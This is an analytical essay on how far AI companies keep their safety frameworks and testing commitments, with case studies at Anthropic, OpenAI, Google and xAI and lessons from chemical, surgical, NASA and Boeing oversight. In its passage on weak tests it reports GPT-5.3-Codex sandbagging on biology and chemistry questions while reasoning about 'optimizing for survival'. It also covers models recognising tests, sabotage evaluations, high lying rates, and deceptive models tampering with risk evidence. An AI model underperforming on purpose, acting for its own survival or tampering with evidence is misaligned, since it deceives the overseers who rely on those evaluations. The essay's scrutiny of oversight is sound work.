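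Some promises to delay also remain. If Anthropic develops an extremely capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if it cannot yet make such an argument but has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can. These conditions are hard to meet, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether they apply. By version 3.4, Anthropic had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which commits it to very little.

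Critics thought Anthropic had gone back on its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the commitments it abandoned, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He also notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when the company made its promises. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment, and says the company is responsible for that.

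GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first, then came to view it more favorably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They argue that Anthropic would otherwise have kept the pledge and later used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding.

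A finding that a model is dangerous once implied a halt. It now leads to a published analysis and a decision by executives, which makes the finding easier to report but also easier to ignore. If Anthropic states plainly in a future Risk Report that one of its models poses a high risk, that will be a sign that the company has become more honest in its assessments. Its response will show whether those assessments still affect what it does.

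### Reading the rule after the test

A company can find a danger in time and then decide that its rule doesn't cover the case. Critics say OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having reached its High threshold in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused the company of omitting safeguards that its framework requires at that level. The safeguards are meant to protect against a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The group argued that OpenAI had also broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

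OpenAI denied this. It said the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards are necessary only if a model combines High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

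Others read the framework differently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led the rankings for completing tasks without help, which made it hard to be sure that the new model lacked autonomy.

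OpenAI's system card contains evidence for both sides. The model completed 12 of the 15 network exercises, and OpenAI wrote that the model's steady progress through long operations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But it solved none of a separate set of multi-stage hacking problems from Irregular, an outside security company.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotage than any model it had evaluated before. It scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. These were short exercises in which Apollo told the model to do damage, so they don't show that it could hide sabotage in a real company. Apollo still warned that such results may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI made that kind of argument for leaving out the extra safeguards.

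Even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI knew this before the launch, because it explained its reading in the system card released with the model. It could have corrected the framework first. Readers have little reason to trust an interpretation published alongside the product it is used to justify, but this one would have been hard to criticise if OpenAI had published it six months earlier. OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, includes a section on misalignment risks and internal deployment, so the company did at least address the subject openly later.

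No independent body settles such disputes before a launch. California's attorney general can investigate afterwards, but his office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. If a company's own wording is enforceable, the company also has a reason to keep that wording loose, and Anthropic has already written a separate document to meet its legal obligations.

Anthropic has handled its own unclear thresholds more openly. One applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI abilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. In July, it clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown. If progress would otherwise have fallen to half its former speed, tools that restored the former speed would double the rate, but progress overall would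 be no faster than before.

The company says it wants this threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found it hard to define. It published both changes with its reasons, so critics can object before the assessment of a particular model depends on them. But the July change also removes one way a model could have crossed the threshold.

### Deciding which models a rule covers

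A company can also avoid a new test by treating a model as a version of one it has already tested, or as a product the rule doesn't cover. The Midas Project reports one case of each, at Google and at xAI. The details below, including the companies' replies, come from Gallagher's article.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about such evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. Google later said that it had also run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed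 the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document much like a system card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update. If so, people had used it for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The timing is suggestive, but Bengio and colleagues describe how developers can greatly improve a model's results on hard problems by letting it use more computing power on each answer, so the older model might also have produced a much higher score.

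Google's promise would apply whether the jump from 31% to 85% came from a new model or from more computing time, because either way it is a material increase in performance. Such a large gain in general reasoning is a good reason to check whether the model can help with a weapon, even though puzzles of this sort don't measure that. If its second reply is accurate, Google tested the update but gave outsiders no way to see the results.

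xAI's case concerns its rule that a model must lie less than half the time on the MASK test. One week after publishing that rule in August 2025, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, which had lied in 71.9% of cases. xAI explained that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

This defence has some merit, since people don't usually ask a coding assistant for its opinions. But a coding model often works with little supervision as it changes files and runs programs, so a false report of what it did could hide serious damage. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater for such models. If xAI had wanted to exempt them, it could have written the exemption into its framework, which was then a week old.

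xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this its "honesty rate", but she also places it just below the limit, so it must be the share of lies. A score so close to the limit says little. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance alone could move the result by about three points either way, and the true rate could well be above 50%. A company that wants to respect the purpose of such a limit would need to aim well below it.

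### Tests that measure too little

A company can allow enough time, apply its rule to the right model and accept whatever the result implies, and still learn little because the test is weak. Tests are often weak because of poor elicitation, meaning that testers don't do enough to bring out the model's abilities. In its framework, Anthropic once told testers to spend 1% of a model's computing power on elicitation. Since October 2024 it has instead asked them to match the effort they would expect from an attacker. The newer standard better reflects what an attacker could get the model to do, but it is much harder for outsiders to verify.

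Irregular's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex show how much effort good elicitation takes. The company gave the model up to 1,000 turns on each problem and used settings meant to get the most out of it. The model often gave up early or asked for hints, despite instructions not to. The testers then restarted it from where it had stopped, whereas less patient testers would have recorded these attempts as failures.

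Even so, the scores are hard to interpret. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of runs on simulated network attacks, while the older GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded in 100%. The newer model also scored lower at finding and exploiting software flaws, at 72% compared with 80%. Irregular did not run all the models in the same software, so the software may explain the difference. Someone who saw only the scores could conclude that the newer model was less dangerous.

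Better elicitation doesn't help much if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues warn that because models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. OpenAI's system card reports that in Apollo's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

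Apollo found low overall rates of hidden deceptive behaviour, similar to those of earlier models. A model's written reasoning may not show why it acted as it did. But sandbagging on biology questions affects the results that a company uses to decide whether a model has crossed a biological threshold.

Sampling is also less likely to catch failures when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model would fail in 1% of ordinary runs, but it recognises 60% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see failures in only 0.4% of runs. The chance of catching at least one failure in 300 runs falls from 95% to about 70%, and testers would need about 750 runs to get back to 95%. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs will be enough. The testers would have to make the tests more realistic or look for signs of the behaviour inside the model.

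Anthropic also warns in its framework that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, a deceptive model could tamper with the evidence as well as with its own answers. The company recommends that developers then investigate whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. A fixed checklist written for earlier models is unlikely to include that step.

### What routine is good for

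Much of what outsiders know about these problems comes from fixed procedures, which is a reason for companies to keep them rather than let skilled testers follow their instincts. Without a schedule, Anthropic could not have admitted that a round of tests was three days late.

Repeating the same tests also lets a company compare models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 60% of its 15 network exercises and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80%. On the 11 old exercises, the earlier model passed nine and the later model ten, which is hardly a difference. On the four new exercises, which were mostly harder, the earlier model passed none and the later model two. The old exercises had become too easy to show much progress, so a company needs to replace some tests. It also needs to keep some the same, because otherwise nobody could tell how much of a change in the overall score came from the choice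 of exercises.

Routine also helps a large company finish work that no single team can do. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's framework with making its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built the filters, but other staff had to fit them into the product, keep them fast, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and make sure that partner companies used them too. He thinks that without a stated company goal, only some of these people would have made the work a priority, and the protection would have been weak. He is unsure whether this goal deserved so much effort.

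Written reports can have a similar effect. After Anthropic published an account of its ASL-3 protections, staff who wanted to weaken one of them were not forbidden to do so, but colleagues often told them that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

A fixed procedure also protects people with little power. In the interviews by Ren and colleagues, one tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, and the tester could only obey or confront his boss. If the company had agreed in advance how many attacks to run and who would receive the results, he could have followed the plan, and his boss would have had to cancel it openly. If a test depends on someone being brave enough to insist on it, it probably won't happen in the week before a big launch.

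A company can test its routine by comparing the results with what outsiders find. One goal in Anthropic's safety roadmap is internal red teaming that finds more than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting ways around its safeguards. Suppose these outsiders report 40 serious weaknesses in a year, and the company's own testers had already found 10 of them. The comparison would show that the routine tests caught only a quarter of the weaknesses the outsiders found, even if the testers had completed every step on time.

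## What audits of companies' commitments have measured

Companies rarely share the records that outsiders would need to compare a developer's own test results with the flaws it missed. Researchers who study whether developers keep their safety commitments have therefore mostly scored published documents against a list of criteria. People sometimes call these studies audits, but unlike financial auditors, the researchers can't require companies to show them internal records.

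### The White House commitments

Seven companies made the first pledges to the White House, eight more signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on eight commitments.

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company red-teams its own models. A company earned a point for each indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

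OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, and the average across all 16 companies was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
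| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights differ because the paper gives Palantir, a data-analysis company, 0% on this commitment in one place and 100% in another. Model weights are the weakest area under either figure. The top figure of 92% is inflated because half the companies made no models that produce images or sound and received full marks by default. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way.

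Red teaming is the commitment closest to evaluation. Seven companies showed that they did internal red teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that theirs covered all the risks named in the pledge. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps to sell the models, but only five published safety evaluations.

The companies also promised to empower their trust and safety teams. To earn the point for this, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. OpenAI and Anthropic did not earn it, and only Google and Inflection did. Both had made safety assessments part of their launch preparations and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Inflection got no points for red teaming, so a company can document an empowered safety team without showing that it has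 tested its own models by attacking them.

A missing point doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and some commitments hardly applied to some signatories. Several, for example, largely did not develop models and had few weights to protect.

The scoring also took considerable judgement. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the scores. Two people scoring by coin flip would agree on 50%, so 76% is about halfway between chance and full agreement. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so one judgement accounts for the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

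A company could also earn a point for a commitment while acting against it in other ways. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted those steps, so that the same standard applied to every company.

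### The wording of twelve frameworks

In a study from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues examined only what safety frameworks promise. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" earned more than "we may consider".

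Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers chose a demanding standard, based on practices that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop, so the low scores are less damning than they may look.

Scores varied most on governance, which made up a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 49%, G42 of Abu Dhabi 38%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%, and the median was 20%. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic got 75% on that criterion for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and no other company got more than 25%. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, the third line of defence. No company promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

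SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scores were generous.

Companies earn marks under these criteria for making a commitment, whatever its quality. A company can earn a good mark for defining a threshold even if that threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. Anthropic received 100% for specifying how often it would test, but it has since replaced that schedule. A new assessment might lower its mark for that change even if its tests had improved.

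### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than documents. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence that the institute's staff had gathered on 37 indicators up to 3 June. The experts could decide how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every area.

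No company scored higher than a C+ overall. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1.

One area, risk assessment, covers tests that companies have carried out rather than promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D-, and the remaining four an F. No company had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do something harmful, with the flagship model under review. Almost no company had an independent expert review its evaluations, and some outside testers were paid by the developer whose model they tested.

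OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to use by its own employees. It said that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", which was too late to inform the decision to allow that use.

The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

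The index also has weaknesses. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. One of the experts leads Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its framework. Companies also get credit for supporting a statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, but that support reflects their political position more than their testing.

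Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it and have the four lowest overall scores. Not answering may have lowered their scores, or companies that care little about safety may also be less likely to answer surveys. Mistral told AFP that the assessment did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so a safeguard that works only on its own servers would be of limited use to it.

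### Promises, evidence and effects

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has also compared companies' safety frameworks without scoring them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what many of the frameworks contain, such as when the company will run evaluations and how it will oversee its own compliance. The list can help readers find commitments missing from a framework, but it doesn't show whether companies kept the commitments they made.

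There is little evidence on that question. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) concluded that the implementation of frameworks "can be mixed". Researchers partly make up for the lack of standardised outside audits by scoring published evidence.

Direct evidence about risk is even rarer. The non-profit FAR.AI found in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI withstood its attacks far better than those of Google and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI also had the best-graded frameworks in the index.

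| Study | Wording of the promise | Public evidence that the company kept it | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Yes, without scores | No | No |
| Stelling and colleagues | Yes, 12 frameworks | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes, 16 companies | No |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes, in one of six areas | Yes, in several areas | Partly, through tests of model behaviour and records of harm |
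| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | No | No | Partly, through attacks on the safeguards of four models |

Almost all the evidence is in the first two columns. Even the entries under "effect on risk" describe how safe a model seems and don't show that a commitment made it safer. A company might have built the same safeguards without the commitment, to avoid lawsuits or satisfy its business customers.

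### Why published routine scores well

Suppose testers at one company discover that a new model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent. The company delays the launch for a month, fixes the problem, and keeps quiet about it on its lawyers' advice. A second company runs a weak test that finds nothing and publishes a ten-page account of it. If researchers score only public documents, only the second company gets the point.

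Companies could miss points by disclosing too little about their tests. Amazon described several kinds of red teaming but did not publish the results, so it got no point for reporting on adversarial tests. Adobe said it red-teamed its image generator internally but did not make clear which risks the tests covered, and it got no point either. The scores do not show how good either company's tests were.

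Secrecy is easiest to justify for the protection of model weights, the area with the lowest average in the White House study, because explaining exactly how weights are guarded could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had published evidence for each security indicator, so other companies could probably disclose more without much danger.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company that discloses little from one that does little. It also has to assume that official statements are true, so an exaggerated account of a test earns the same credit as an accurate one. Its assessments can therefore be biased for or against a company.

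Companies can also raise scores like these without running any more tests. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 had written for each criterion. This is evidence, as they say, that companies could do better, but it also means that a company with the median score of 18% could triple its score by writing a new document. The researchers describe the resulting gain in safety as an assumption, because it depends on better frameworks being associated with lower risk.

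The case for scoring documents anyway is that a public promise gives employees, journalists and courts something to hold the company to. A company that has to explain its tests may also notice that they are weak. These benefits depend on somebody later comparing the document with the company's conduct, which scoring alone doesn't do.

### Do companies with better documents test better?

The grades in the AI Safety Index give a rough measure of how closely companies' scores for safety frameworks track their scores for risk assessment. Converting the letter grades to numbers gives a correlation of about 0.95 across the nine companies, where 1 would mean that the two grades rise together in a straight line and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

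The relationship between companies' grades for frameworks and for risk assessment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same panel graded both areas, and an expert who admires a company's framework may grade its tests more generously. Much of the evidence for both grades also came from the companies' own publications. Among the three leading companies the relationship disappears, since their framework grades range from a C to a B- but all three got a C+ for risk assessment.

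Using different graders helps a little. Eight companies appear in both the study by Stelling and colleagues and the one by Wang and colleagues. Their overall framework scores and their red-teaming points, out of three, have a correlation of about 0.87. But a company that writes detailed frameworks probably also writes detailed accounts of its red teaming, so both scores may partly measure willingness to publish.

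The index's grades for current harms depend less on what companies write about themselves, because they draw on outside tests of how models behave. Their correlation with the framework grades is lower, at about 0.70. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no framework, yet both got a C- for current harms. Meta, whose framework earned a C-, got a D- for current harms. The current-harms grades also consider lawsuits, privacy and military work, so they are a poor measure of testing for dangerous capabilities.

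There are so few companies that one or two different grades could noticeably change any of these figures. Still, the figures don't support the idea that companies with good documents generally test less than their competitors. The whole explanation for the figures may be that large, rich developers can afford both policy staff and testers.

The figures also don't rule out substitution, because a framework can displace testing at a company that still tests more than its rivals. For example, a large developer might spend 20 staff-weeks testing each new model, then adopt a framework whose paperwork reduces this to 12. A small developer with no framework might spend four. A study comparing the two would show that the developer with the framework tests three times as much, even though the framework reduced its testing by eight staff-weeks per model.

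To detect whether safety commitments displace real evaluation, researchers would have to follow companies over time. They could ask the same outside experts to attack each developer's models every year, and record what share of the serious flaws the developer had already found. Suppose that share rises from 40% to 50% at companies that adopt a safety framework, but from 40% to 55% at similar companies that don't. The adopters' smaller improvement would be some evidence of displacement. If they had improved more than the other companies, that would be evidence that frameworks help.

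Finding similar companies would be difficult because developers choose when to adopt a framework, and the largest ones already have one. Wang and colleagues recommend a simpler first step, which is for companies to publish what they have done to meet a commitment six months after making it, and whether they changed anything because of it.

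## What other industries found when firms checked themselves

Older industries have more firms and longer records than AI, so researchers have been able to follow companies in those industries over time. They measured how much chemical plants polluted and how many patients died after surgery, both before and after a safety procedure was introduced. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, investigators with access to internal documents worked out why existing procedures hadn't prevented the accidents.

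### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the chemical industry was already falling, and the share with a favourable view dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between companies, so accidents at careless firms hurt careful ones too. In October 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

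The programme's six codes listed over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify the report. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

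In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members of a voluntary programme cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They could compare the two groups because US law makes all but the smallest factories report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not they are members. They used reports from 3,606 plants for 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's pollution with the amount expected for its size and product. The plants belonged to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

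Firms that joined the programme polluted more for their size and type than firms that didn't, and from 1990 they improved more slowly. In a second comparison, which included the years before the programme, the yearly rate of improvement rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members.

The first of these results is uncertain. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself at other times, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming the programme did harm, but more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster than non-members.

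Their explanation is that some firms joined for protection. A heavy polluter could cite its membership after an accident, and as long as outsiders couldn't tell members apart, it benefited from the programme's reputation without paying for cleaner plants. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the programme could easily have looked like a success to anyone who didn't compare members with non-members.

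King and Lenox contrast this with the American nuclear industry, whose Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspected its members' plants. The institute twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, considered it highly successful. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator's role may not fully explain that success. Still, the contrast suggests an industry's own procedure is more likely to improve safety when an informed outsider can check the results and punish a firm that only pretends to take part.

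The chemical industry later moved some way in this direction. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his and Lenox's research played a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

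### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The operating team confirms them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, the team checks that it has the right patient, that it has given any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and that no sponge is missing.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports patient outcomes at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced the checklist. Hospitals around the world then adopted it quickly. In Ontario, Canada, the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, starting in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compares the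 three months before and the three months after 101 hospitals there introduced one.

| | Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | Urbach and colleagues, 101 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | Fell from 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | Fell from 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes, both | No, neither |

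One explanation for the difference is that staff in Ontario used the checklist less well. Each of the eight hospitals in the first study had a local project leader, management support, and information from the researchers about its own weak points. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted these self-reported figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The ministry hadn't required team training, though 97 of the 101 hospitals ran a special programme or education of some kind.

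Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death fell only for patients whose checklist was complete. This doesn't prove that completing it saved them, since staff may skip items in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

Another explanation is that the first study overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room did not change the result, but the staff knew about the study either way. The Ontario study also lacked a comparison group, but it included nearly every hospital in the province that performed surgery, rather than a few that had agreed to take part in research.

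The two studies conflict less than their main figures suggest. Ontario's patients faced less risk to begin with, and 61% of the operations there didn't require a hospital stay. In the 2009 study, deaths at the four hospitals in richer countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. The Ontario figures rule out a halving of deaths but are consistent with a reduction of up to a fifth, or about 140 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations.

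Later results have been mixed too, according to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies. Some of the best came from Scotland, where the checklist was part of a national safety programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that deaths after surgery fell there by 36.6% in relative terms, with no similar trend among patients who didn't have surgery. The rest of the programme may have contributed to the fall.

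Completion rates can mislead. One of the poorer hospitals in the 2009 study never carried out all six of the safety steps that researchers tracked for any patient, so its completion rate was zero both before and after the checklist was introduced. But the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist probably helped by getting staff to do something that prevents infections, and Ontario's public figures could not show whether that was happening.

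### Columbia and NASA's safety staff

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the edge of the left wing. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident.

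NASA's requirements did not allow the shuttle's external tank to shed foam that could damage the shuttle. Yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had found the same habit in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster and called it "normalization of deviance". *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes this as accepting a degraded state as normal because it has had no visible consequences so far.

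While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. Safety staff attended the meetings where engineers and managers discussed the foam, but did little to challenge the conclusions. The Board said this was because the safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money and couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own. They had to either accept the programme's analysis or argue against colleagues who nearly always had more information. The engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, which was very hard without the pictures.

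The Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs. It would control the technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The proposal goes well beyond including safety staff in meetings, which NASA already did. A review is more likely to catch a danger if the reviewers have the money for their own analysis and the power to refuse approval. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by comparison, can recommend a delay but cannot order one.

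NASA later gave its engineers more independence from programme managers, and the shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. That record is weak evidence that the reform worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 more safe flights was about 68%.

### Boeing's delegated certification

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft. As it does with other large manufacturers, it had let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers.

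In November 2016, while the 737 MAX was being certified, Boeing surveyed its employees who worked on certification. Of those who answered, 39% had experienced "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The US House transportation committee obtained the survey during an 18-month investigation and published its final report in September 2020. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), also found signs of undue pressure on these employees.

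The committee reported that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

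Boeing also had a financial reason to play down how new the software was. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots who already flew the older 737 needed simulator training for the MAX. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing presented the system's good performance in a military tanker as sufficient evidence of safety, although the system worked differently in the MAX. Google made a similar argument in 2026 when it said its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied to a much-improved Deep Think.

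Delegating safety checks to manufacturers can work. The FAA has relied on it for decades, and between early 2009 and the first MAX crash, US airlines lost only one passenger in an accident. Manufacturers know their aircraft best, and a regulator would struggle to hire enough specialists to check every part. But the arrangement depends on employees passing bad news to the regulator, and many at Boeing feared the consequences of speaking up. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say over which employees may do this work and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with them.

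### How far the comparison holds

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so new that its developers must invent safety from scratch. In the disasters they review, people usually knew about the hazard beforehand, but the organisation failed to act because of deadlines, incentives or a dislike of bad news. None of these causes is specific to rockets or aircraft. For example, when an internal test showed that Silicon Valley Bank was vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses linked to rising rates set off the run that destroyed it. An AI developer could do the same by adjusting a threshold that one of its models is about to cross.

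The paper also gives an example from software. At Google and other large internet companies, engineers and managers agree in advance how much a service may fail. A service that should be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes a month. Once it has used up this "error budget", the engineers can hold back new features. Executives can still overrule them, but the company's culture discourages this, and a written review is expected afterwards.

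This is close to a test that can change a release, but Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on leaders committing to reliability. A company that loses money during outages has a financial reason to make that commitment. Outages are also common and easy to measure, whereas an AI developer has no comparable record of how often its models have helped someone build a biological weapon.

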